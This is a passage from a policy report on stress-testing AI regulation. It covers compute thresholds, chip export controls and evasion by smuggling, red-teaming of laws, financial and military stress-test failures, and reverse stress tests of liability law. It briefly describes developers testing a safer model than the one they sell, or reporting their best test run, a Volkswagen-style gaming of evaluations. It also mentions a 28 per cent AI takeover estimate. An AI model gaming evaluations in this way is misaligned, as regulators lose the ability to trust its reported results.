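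**Using several proxies** can make a rule better or worse, depending on how drafters combine them. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. As computing became cheaper, models above the first threshold could have fallen below the second and escaped the law. With "or" in place of "and", the law would have missed fewer models but caught more harmless ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using computation to choose which models to evaluate, then using the evaluation results to determine which rules apply. This is a good arrangement for large models, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold would never be evaluated.

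Legislators can also leave the detail to a code or technical standard. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which officials can revise without reopening the law. But Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only one chapter, so companies under the same law have accepted different ways of showing that they comply. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* adds that regulators struggle to challenge companies' self-assessments because technical and legal vocabularies often do not match.

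*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the premise that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking. Writing fewer prescriptive rules would certainly mean fewer misspecified ones, but a rule that will eventually fail can be worth having until then. The supercomputer controls, for example, worked at first. The case is stronger for giving such rules an expiry date, so that a legislature has to defend them again.

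These remedies work only if the regulator knows that the proxy is failing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues for oversight systems that can detect when their own instruments are losing accuracy. For a computation threshold, the regulator could test a sample of models from below the threshold every year, including small ones given a long time to run. If the dangerous models it finds are all just below the threshold, the regulator can lower it, but if some used only a hundredth of the threshold amount, the regulator needs a different measure.

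## Testing AI policies against the responses of those they affect

If developers are deliberately keeping their models just below a computation threshold, lowering it does little good, because they will aim for just below the new one too. This is an example of strategic adaptation, in which companies, states or officials change their behaviour in response to a rule and so alter what the rule achieves.

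A policy usually looks better than it is in a scenario that assumes nobody will change their behaviour in response. Suppose ten developers are training models above the threshold when the law passes. If drafters assume that none will change their plans, they will expect the regulator to receive ten sets of test results. But if six developers decide to stay just below the threshold, the regulator will receive only four, and the six untested models may be just as dangerous as the others.

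Economists have known about this problem since the 1970s. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may not hold under a new policy, because the policy changes how people act. This is now called the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Before a law sets a threshold for training computation, developers use as much computation as they need for a good model, so it is a fair guide to ability. Afterwards they have a reason to get the same ability some other way, which weakens the link between computation and ability that justified the threshold.

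### Finding each actor's best response

Testers can allow for adaptation by playing the policy forward in rounds:

1. List the actors, including the officials who will enforce the rule.
2. Write down what each actor wants and what it could do, including breaking the law and lobbying to change it.
3. Find each actor's best response, meaning the move that serves its aims best given what the others are doing.
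4. Run the policy again with those responses.
5. Repeat until no one gains by moving.

In an invented example, the tests that the law requires cost a developer £20 million in fees and delay. The developer could instead stay just below the threshold and recover the lost ability by running the model for longer, at an extra cost of £5 million. To discourage this, the law says that a developer who deliberately avoids the threshold must do the tests anyway and pay a penalty. If *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the avoidance and *F* is the penalty in millions of pounds, the expected cost of staying below is:

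5 + *p* × (20 + *F*)

Complying costs 20, so the choice flips when *p* = 15 / (20 + *F*).

| Penalty | Developer complies if the detection rate is above |
|---|---|
| £10 million | 50% |
| £30 million | 30% |
| £55 million | 20% |
| £130 million | 10% |

Suppose the penalty is £30 million and the regulator detects 20 per cent of cases. Staying below costs £15 million on average, so the developer does that. The regulator then doubles its detection rate to 40 per cent, which raises the average cost to £25 million, and the developer complies. Inspectors now find nothing, so the finance ministry cuts the regulator's budget until it would detect only 10 per cent of cases. The average cost of staying below falls to £10 million, and the developer goes back to it. The game never settles, because each side's best response gives the other a reason to change its own. The legislature could end the cycle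 by requiring enough inspections to keep detection above 30 per cent, even in years when they find nothing.

The result also depends on the list of moves. If the developer could escape the law by training the model abroad for an extra £12 million, it would do so whether detection was 20 or 40 per cent. Drafters would then have to apply the law to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. They also have to guess the developer's costs. If staying below the threshold costs £1 million instead of £5 million, a £30 million penalty works only if detection is above 38 per cent.

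### Chips built to fit the export limits

American controls on AI chips have gone through several such rounds. The table is based on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, with details from the sources named below the table.

| Date | US government's move | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips for China | Nvidia sells China slower versions, the A800 and H800 |
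| October 2023 | Restricts those versions, and sales to Chinese companies' units abroad | Nvidia designs three more chips; Chinese companies rent computing abroad |
| January 2025 | Announces worldwide licensing, then says in May that it will not enforce it | Data centres multiply in countries such as Singapore |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Too early to tell |

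Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the speed at which its A100 chip exchanges data with other chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Nvidia said the new chip met the government's "clear test". Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia plans three AI chips for China after US restrictions* reports that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s by August 2023.

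In its reply, the government also gave some thought to how others would best respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the agency had found chips outside the limits that were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. The agency therefore changed the limits and added one on "performance density", to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) took the revision as a signal to chip designers not to bother making chips for China, because "The rules will catch up."

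After the US revised its export rules, Nvidia designed three more chips for China. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* found that the designs were right at the new limits, and that one was over 20 per cent faster than the restricted H100 at running trained language models. This was a sensible response because the government had taken a year to revise its rules, and Nvidia kept the money it had earned from the A800 before the revision ended sales of that chip.

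Chinese companies could also get computing power without importing chips, by renting it in data centres outside China. The Bureau noted this practice in the 2023 rule and asked for comments on regulating cloud providers, but it did not restrict such renting until three years later. By then, Chinese technology companies leased about 65 per cent of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A tester could have found this gap in 2022 by noting that Chinese developers wanted computing power and listing every way they could get it.

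Other buyers broke the law by smuggling chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and relabelled some with a made-up brand. One man and his Texas company pleaded guilty. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, they are accused of using a hair dryer to remove stickers from real servers, then putting the stickers on dummies to fool compliance officers. Engadget also cites a Bloomberg report that US officials believe China has obtained more than 115,000 smuggled chips. Nvidia says it has followed the rules.

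The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The same day, the law firm Morrison Foerster published an alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which advised operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

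In the next round, an operator could run ten unconnected sites with 700 chips each and stay below the limit at every one. The rule would still make it hard for Chinese customers to train one large model across the sites, but they could run finished models on all 7,000 chips.

The government has also changed its aims. It began approving sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the chips the smugglers had traded, and by May 2026 it had approved about 880,000 H200s and comparable or less advanced chips for Chinese buyers. As of 1 December, American authorities were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and had put it on a trade blacklist. Nvidia had just promised to make some foreign data centres use a tool that verifies where its chips are. It had opposed a bill that would require such checks and that Congress may pass this month.

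The controls may still have achieved something despite evasion on this scale, because smuggled chips cost more and the A800 was worse than the A100 for large training runs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans backfire by pushing Chinese chipmakers to innovate. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a stress test should also include innovation by Chinese chipmakers, because it could outlast the controls.

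### Predicted responses to AI laws

The evidence about AI laws themselves is much thinner and consists mostly of predictions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways to obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They included only moves that would be lawful and would leave the company better off. A company could:

- **Relocate part of the work.** It could run its AI outside the European Union and have a person there make the final decision, then argue that no AI output had reached Europe.
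- **Claim an exemption.** It could present commercial work as scientific research.
- **Choose a lighter category.** It could market teaching software, which the Act treats as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

Yew and colleagues say such conduct was little documented when they wrote, so they rely on cases from other fields. Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because the conduct at issue took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case. The Act's drafters had foreseen some relocation and extended the Act to foreign companies whose AI output is used in Europe.

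Pistillo and Villalobos likewise describe ways developers could get round computation thresholds, but no cases of developers using them for that purpose. Besides distillation and longer running times, a developer could train a small model and then enlarge it, which saves 20 to 76 per cent of the computation. With a 76 per cent saving, a model that would have needed twice the European threshold would need about half the threshold.

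Staying below the threshold may not help developers much in Europe, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation. If developers had to disclose their training computation, regulators could also check whether models cluster just below the threshold. Many models at 95 per cent of the threshold and hardly any at 105 per cent would be good evidence of deliberate avoidance.

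In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could similarly test selectively, by testing a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells, or by running a test several times and reporting the best result. A regulator could make both harder by running its own tests on the released version, with questions the developer has not seen.

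### Playing the prosecutor under SB 1047

Officials also adapt to laws. In August 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Neil Chilson tested how people might misuse their powers under the bill. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) draws on his time at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He says he opposed the bill from the start and considered the motives behind it deeply misguided.

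In his first scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. The update causes $400 million of damage, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her dialysis machine fails. A small subcontractor had checked the update with a tool built on a large developer's AI model, and the model missed the error.

Chilson plays a prosecutor who wants a famous win. The subcontractor has little money, so the prosecutor goes after the AI developer. The bill's threshold for this kind of harm is $500 million, but it also covers other grave harms "of comparable severity", and $400 million is arguably close enough. The bill requires reasonable care, and the prosecutor presents the accident itself as evidence that the developer did not take it. The prosecutor does not have to convince a court, because a developer may settle to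 avoid years of litigation. Chilson says an overwhelming majority of comparable FTC cases end in settlements.

In the other scenario, no accident has happened, but the official in charge wants to stop AI development. The bill requires developers to submit their safety plans. The official investigates each plan as it arrives, demands more information and perhaps asks a court to halt training in the meantime. The official could also issue guidance that reasonable care rules out releasing open models.

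Supporters answered the bill's critics in general terms. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and considered it light-touch because developers would write their own safety plans. Anthropic gave it measured support because it expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, pointed to amendments that limited key duties to models under the developer's control.

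The amended text is a better answer to Chilson than these arguments. It required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, and allowed civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm. The hostile official could therefore still cause delays but would struggle to fine a developer that had hurt nobody. The prosecutor would still have a case, because people were harmed.

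Chilson acknowledges that the bill improved when legislators removed criminal penalties, fees on developers and a new agency with power to set requirements before release. He adds that supporters had dismissed many of the concerns behind these changes as fanciful. This is a fair argument for testing bills earlier, but Google, Meta and OpenAI were also lobbying against the bill, so the amendments may have had little to do with this kind of test. Some advocates complained that the changes had weakened the bill. Limits on overzealous officials can also protect careless developers, and Chilson did not test for that. He listed an auditor who wants to keep a client happy as a possible scenario but did not play it out.

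Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. Since the bill never took effect, nobody can check whether prosecutors would have behaved as Chilson predicted.

### Role-play, equations and simulated companies

Chilson's exercise was a role-play with one player. Testers can also build a game-theoretic model, as in the £20 million example, or give the roles to AI language models.

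| Method | What it can find | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Moves the drafters had not thought of | How often real actors would make them |
| Game-theoretic model | The point at which an actor's choice flips | Moves the modeller left out |
| Language-model agents | Loopholes in the actual wording, over many runs | Whether real companies would act the same way |

Role-play works best when the players have done the job and want to win. Chilson knew how prosecutors use settlements, something most drafters of an AI law would not know. But one person's role-play also reflects their opinions, so a supporter of SB 1047 should have played the careless developer against Chilson's prosecutor.

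The direction of a game-theoretic result is usually more reliable than its numbers. A higher penalty means the regulator needs less detection, whatever the developer's costs, but the 30 per cent figure is only as reliable as the guess of £5 million. Real companies may not calculate this way. A developer might comply at a loss because its staff would otherwise resign, or avoid the threshold out of dislike for regulators.

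In a simulation with language-model agents, each agent receives a role, a set of aims and the text of the law, and the agents respond to one another for several rounds. Because they can read the law, their responses may reveal that a phrase such as "comparable severity" is open to argument, which a model made of costs and probabilities would not show. Researchers can also run the simulation thousands of times at low cost, but runs of one language model share its tendencies, so they are not equivalent to the responses of thousands of independent companies. Developers train these models to be helpful and law-abiding, so the agents may play a smuggler or an ambitious prosecutor too politely, and small changes in their instructions can change what they do.

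Past cases are a poor way to check such a simulation. An agent playing a chip company in 2022 was probably trained on text about the A800, so it may reproduce what Nvidia did instead of predicting it. A fairer check would use a rule that came into force after the agents' training data ended. Testers could simulate responses to the November 2026 chip rule now, publish them, and compare them a year later with what data centre operators, chip designers and smugglers have done.

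## How stress tests produce false assurance

A plan can pass a stress test and still fail in a future that the testers could have included. Most AI policies are too new to show how often this happens, but financial regulators have tested mortgage companies and banks shortly before real crises, and some that passed soon needed rescuing. Most causes of false assurance leave signs that a reader can spot without rerunning the test.

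### Scenarios that are too mild

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American home loans, about $5.2 trillion worth in June 2008. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter whether each company had enough capital, the money that absorbs losses, to survive ten bad years. Frame, Gerardi and Willen recount in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the test took almost a decade to develop. When it came into force in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company that could pass it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

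On their reported accounts, both companies passed the stress test in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, though corrected accounts later showed that Fannie Mae had barely enough capital in 2003. In September 2008 the government declared both insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually paid them $187.5 billion.

House prices fell 11 per cent from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario and almost 18 per cent in reality. Frame and colleagues don't condemn the test for that alone, because guarding against every conceivable slump could cost more than it saves, but they do criticise the scenario's timing. OFHEO copied the price path of one southern region from 1984 to 1993, so prices rose 2 per cent over the first ten quarters before they fell. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, and in the scenario many got through those years while their homes were gaining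 value.

A stress test that never requires more than a simple rule does is probably too mild. From 2003 to 2007, the stress test required Freddie Mac to hold capital of less than 2 per cent of its assets, while a much cruder legal minimum required 3 to 4.5 per cent. Scenarios for testing an AI law would be too mild in a similar way if the dangerous model always appeared after the regulator had finished hiring its staff.

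### Scenarios that share an assumption

OFHEO ran two scenarios, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates, but both used the same house prices, the same model of borrowers' behaviour and the same loans. OFHEO built the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. At the end of 2007, the actual two-year default rate on the companies' 30-year fixed-rate loans was about 2 per cent, while the model predicted about 0.5 per cent.

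Frame and colleagues reran the test with better models. The table shows when estimated losses on these loans, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, would have exceeded the legal minimum capital.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About the start of 2007 |
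| Updated, with extra variables such as local unemployment | Late 2007 | Late 2006 |

The right-hand column depends on hindsight, but OFHEO could have produced the middle one at the time. Even the best version gives less than two years' warning, because it keeps OFHEO's assumption that the companies would take on no new loans after the test date. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The General Accounting Office had advised against including future loans, since any estimate of them would be speculative. That was a reasonable worry, but because both scenarios left them out, OFHEO could not see how much depended on them.

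European supervisors made a similar mistake in their July 2010 bank stress test, when investors already doubted that some governments could repay their debts. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), the test did not include a government default. Banks had to write down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the much larger amount they held for other purposes. Two Irish banks passed and later needed a lot of new capital, mostly from the Irish government.

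Jackson's four AI futures all assume large benefits, so testing a strategy against them can't show how it would perform if the benefits were small. A tester can find shared assumptions like this one by listing what stays the same across the scenarios, and can then add a scenario in which the most important assumption is false.

### Averages that hide a fatal case

The European Banking Authority (EBA) tried to fix these problems in 2011. It assumed a deeper recession and made banks set money aside for losses on all their government bonds. The amount depended on two assumptions: a cut in each government's credit rating, and a loss of 40 per cent if the government defaulted.

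Suppose the lower rating implies a 10 per cent chance of default, and the bank would lose 40 per cent of the bond's value in a default. The bank then sets aside the expected loss of 4 per cent, but the test covers neither of the possible outcomes, which are a 40 per cent loss and no loss. City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that the EBA had no scenario in which governments defaulted, and that a member of the European Parliament complained that market prices already implied a 50 per cent loss on Greek debt.

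The overall result was also an average. In the adverse scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 8.9 to 7.7 per cent, still above the 5 per cent pass mark, and only eight of the 90 banks failed. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed but was close to collapse less than 12 weeks later. It had emerged from the test as one of the safest banks in Europe, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011).

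The European Commission replied that the market for government debt had worsened since July, as Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports. This is a weak defence, because the test should have covered such a worsening. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

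A reader should therefore ask for the worst individual result and check whether any input averages disaster with no disaster. A test of an AI plan against "moderately difficult" alignment may have this fault if the plan's drafters believe that alignment is either tractable or very hard.

### Tests controlled by the plan's owners

In the summer of 2002, the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game to assess new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a hostile power in the Gulf in 2007. Expecting an American attack, he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Zenko (2015) says in *Millennium Challenge* that 19 American ships sank, which Van Riper recalled taking five or ten minutes. The controllers then refloated the ships and continued the game.

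Van Riper complains in his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, a number they based on what the American side needed to continue. From 29 July they directed his forces themselves. They forbade him to use chemical weapons and scripted the surrender of two islands because the American side could not gather enough troops to take all four. The American side fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007.

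General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the game, defended it at the Pentagon in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment in planning and command, not a contest. Real troops were waiting to take part, and their transport planes were available for only 36 hours. The simulated ships were close to shore only because the real ships had to stay in coastal training lanes and the computer copied their positions. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic in the simulation.

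These are good reasons for restarting the game, and they also make Van Riper's quick victory weak evidence about a real battle. But the American side's later success is no better as evidence, because the command admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted". Kernan held back two of the four main concepts as not ready, so the command did not approve everything it had tested. The command could have recorded the sinking as one result, restarted, and reported the rest separately as a rehearsal.

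Tests can go wrong this way unintentionally. In the 2011 EU-wide stress test, banks estimated their own losses, and the European Banking Authority had to send them extra guidance because some early estimates were too optimistic, according to HOFINET's *European Banking Authority Publishes the EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011).

For *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wrote the plan (Plan A), the world in which it unfolds and the estimates that rank it above most of its rivals. The group invites readers to ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen if an AI company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, but these are a weaker check than a branch written by another team. Lifland's estimates put the chance of AI takeover under Plan A at 28 per cent, so another team could write a branch in which America carries out the plan and AI takes over anyway. If a plan succeeds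 in every branch where governments adopt it, the scenarios mostly illustrate the plan rather than test it.

### Options and standards that cannot fail

The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, which almost any result would have met. Vague AI policies can likewise pass every scenario. For example, a promise to "keep options open" always passes if nobody has to say which options, for how long, or what would be given up to keep them.

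Readers should apply a similar check to Fist and colleagues' "low-regret" policies and the Carnegie Endowment's "robust" guidance, looking for a specific future and a result that would have made the authors drop each recommendation. If they find none, the label shows only that the authors were confident in the recommendation, not that they tested it.

Standards can also change once the results are known. After eight banks failed the EBA's test in 2011, their national supervisors said publicly that the banks would have passed if the EBA had counted capital raised or planned after its April deadline and some reserves its rules excluded. A German bank withdrew late in the process after the EBA refused to count part of its capital. Because the EBA had set its rules beforehand, anyone could see that the banks had failed and judge the supervisors' excuses. Without a dated statement of the standard,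 readers can't tell whether it changed.

### Evidence for the safeguards

The eight European failures are modest evidence for fixing failure conditions in advance. But OFHEO also fixed its rules in advance, then kept them for years after they stopped working. Testers should keep the conditions fixed during each test and review them before the next one.

Independent scenario writers can find things the organisers miss. Kernan admitted that his staff hadn't thought about the ships' positions until Van Riper attacked. The general who lost the ships, B. B. Bell, later set up at least 20 teams to play the adversary.

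But formal independence isn't enough. OFHEO was a separate regulator, but it depended on Congress for its annual budget, and a 2005 budget provision withheld its money until its director was replaced. Janssen proposes that testers report to an independent board committee, have no financial stake in carrying out the strategy, and record any refusal of access as a finding. This scheme is still unproven, and he suggests testing it by giving boards the same decision with and without the testers' report.

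The evidence for putting a rival plan through the same test is indirect. Frame and colleagues exposed the weakness of OFHEO's model by running better models on the same scenario. Drafters could also include a deliberately bad plan, because the test is too easy if that plan passes.

**Disclosure** has a mixed record. The EBA released details of each bank's government debt, so outsiders could assume larger losses on it. But the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that supervisors usually choose milder scenarios when they intend to publish the results. OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, published every equation in its test. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the two companies take risks that the model did not capture. It seems better to publish the standard, the results and the failures, but keep some scenarios secret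 until the plan being tested is final. Regulators also need a remedy ready for those that fail. The 2009 US bank test was credible partly because the Treasury stood ready to provide capital.

Secrecy also does harm by delaying findings. Van Riper classified his report, and the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) says a researcher requested it in 2013. It became public only in 2024, far too late to inform debate about the war in Iraq.

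### A reverse stress test of a liability law

**A reverse stress test** starts from a plan's failure and works back to the futures that would cause it. For example, on the EBA's figures, the banks held government debt equal to 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, so a further loss of about 17 per cent on that debt would have cut their combined capital ratio from 7.7 per cent to the 5 per cent pass mark. Supervisors could then have asked whether such a loss was plausible. The method stops testers from choosing only futures in which the plan survives, but no trial seems to have shown that it leads to better plans.

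The same method works on a strict liability law for AI developers. Suppose a developer could delay a release to make a disaster less likely. The law has failed if the developer releases the system on time even though the delay would have been well worth it for society. A developer that thinks only about money will do this if:

*C* > *r* × *q* × *A*

*C* is the cost of the delay, *r* is how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster, *q* is the chance that victims can prove their case and collect, and *A* is the most the developer can pay. The law deters the developer from skipping the delay only if *A* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *q*). In this invented example, a disaster would do £1,000 billion of damage and the delay cuts its probability by 4 percentage points, so the delay is worth £40 billion to society.

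| Future | Cost of delay | Chance that victims collect | Developer must be able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rivals | £3 billion | 50% | £150 billion |
| A rival is close behind | £10 billion | 50% | £500 billion |
| Several companies' systems cause the disaster together | £3 billion | 10% | £750 billion |
| A small firm releases the system | £30 million | 50% | £1.5 billion |

A large developer that could pay £50 billion would release the system on time in each of the first three futures, and a small firm worth £100 million would do the same in the fourth. Liability can therefore fail in futures much more ordinary than the one in AI 2027, even if the courts work and nobody has lost control of anything.

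The drafters could require developers to carry £200 billion of insurance. If insurers charged less to developers that delayed, a developer with no close rivals would save up to £4 billion, enough to justify a delay that cost £3 billion. The saving would be too small if a rival was close behind, and only £0.8 billion if several companies shared the blame. Insurers might also refuse to offer so much cover. The drafters should therefore add a direct duty to test the system before release, which would not depend on what the developer could pay. They should then run a reverse test on that duty too, starting with a developer that tests a safer version than the one it sells.

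## How often stress tests have changed decisions

A reverse stress test may show that a liability law fails whenever a rival is close behind, and the drafters may still leave the bill unchanged. Researchers outside AI have reviewed scenario exercises several times but could not determine how often exercises leave decisions unchanged. Few organisations check what happened to their plans after an exercise, and those that report a success can mean anything from a lively meeting to a new law.

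### Four levels of change

The scale below runs from the weakest kind of change to the strongest.

| Level | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed | People noticed a weakness or changed their minds | Notes of the meeting, or answers to the same questions before and after |
| Redrafted | Someone changed the wording of the plan | Both versions, with dates and the reason for the edit |
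| Different option | Decision-makers chose another course | A record of the option they preferred before the test |
| Money or law | They moved a budget or changed a legal duty | The budget or legal text, and a reason to think it would not have changed anyway |

Every level needs some record from before the test. Suppose a minister decides in March to replace the computation threshold with duties tied to measured abilities, officials hold a workshop in April, and the government announces the new duties in May. Anyone who sees only the workshop and the announcement will credit the workshop with the change. A dated note from March would show that the minister had already decided.

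The scale measures how firmly decision-makers acted, not whether they were right, since they could move a lot of money to the wrong place. A plan that passes a demanding test should usually stay as it is, so even excellent tests would leave many decisions unchanged. But a department that changes nothing should be able to show that its plan met a standard set in advance. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the plan passed or officials ignored the test.

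### Why the reviews give no rate

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning. It found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim, and no study that had thoroughly checked afterwards whether organisations that analysed scenarios ended up with more robust strategies. Lempert and three colleagues from RAND Europe, who did the research for the review, practise and promote such methods themselves.

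Only one of the studies measured organisations' results. Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in the British water supply and IT consulting industries. The profits may have come first, though, since a successful firm can more easily spare the time for scenarios.

Reviews of climate planning have the same gap. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) brings together four systematic reviews covering 112 case studies, some of which may appear more than once. In a review of 23 cases, fewer than half of the teams monitored what happened afterwards, and those that did usually stopped when the project ended. In another review, of 43 Arctic cases, most groups never rated their options, so they had no ranking to compare with later decisions. Most teams probably lacked the time, staff or money to do more.

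These reviews cover scenario planning in general, including many exercises that never tested a plan, and none is about AI. They therefore can't show how often stress tests have changed decisions. Counting published successes wouldn't show this either, because organisations have little reason to write up a workshop that changed nothing.

Governments that recommend stress-testing give few examples of its effects. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2025), a short official case study, gives one specific example, but it involves a Delphi exercise, in which experts give their opinions anonymously, rather than a stress test. The exercise helped the Food Standards Agency set its research priorities. The Environment Agency's account of its monitoring workshop does not mention any priority that changed.

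### A water plan in southern California

The best-documented case outside finance is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles. In 2005 the agency wrote a long-range plan to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency test the plan from 2007 using Robust Decision Making. The written plan records what the agency intended before the test.

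RAND built a computer model of the region's water and used it to test the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its own targets. The agency decided that the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, reached $3.75 billion, 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

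Most failures shared three conditions: rainfall declined by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change cut imports more than expected. Lempert and colleagues say the plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur together. This is a little generous to the plan, because the three conditions explain 70 per cent of the high-cost cases (Lempert 2008, *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*), which leaves about 36 failures with other causes.

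RAND then compared the plan with alternatives. Under the adaptive plans, the agency would check supply against demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold.

| Plan | Futures in which it costs too much, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never updated | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly updates | About 30 |
| The same, with more recycling and more water stored from wet years | 25 |

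According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency chose the last of these. Making every improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. The choice counts as a different option on the scale. Placing it at the top level would require evidence that the agency's budget or legal commitments changed as a result.

The updates account for 90 of the 95 failures removed. They are also the easiest part of the decision to promise, because the agency does not have to do anything difficult until supply falls short. The model assumes that managers will act when that happens.

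RAND's two accounts differ on what the agency decided to do first. Lempert's 2008 slides mention investment in water efficiency, while the 2013 account mentions recycling and storage. The agency may have changed its mind or done all of these things. A dated decision paper would be better evidence than either account.

RAND also surveyed the managers, technical staff, local politicians and residents who attended its four workshops. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenarios that RAND's algorithm had found. Participants strongly agreed that the algorithm's scenarios gave results they could use in planning, and only somewhat agreed that traditional scenarios did. But they strongly disagreed that the algorithm's scenarios were easy to explain to decision-makers.

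After the fourth workshop, 35 per cent said the consequences of bad climate change now appeared more serious than before, and 40 per cent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. This is evidence of the lowest level of change, and it is weak, because people had just spent a session on what could go wrong when they were asked to recall their earlier views. It is also odd that so many people raised their estimates of probability after using a method designed to avoid probabilities. RAND would have learned more by asking the same questions before and after. Chermack and colleagues surveyed participants before and after another scenario project in a 2006 study, but they asked about conversation skills, not about the decision.

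Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) recorded the workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers*, partly as a basis for refining the method, so the sessions served RAND's research as well as the agency. Lempert and colleagues say that many other water agencies have since begun to use the method. As one sign of this, planning slides from the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California describe the district and Denver as "exploring" the approach.

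### The Colorado River and terrorism insurance

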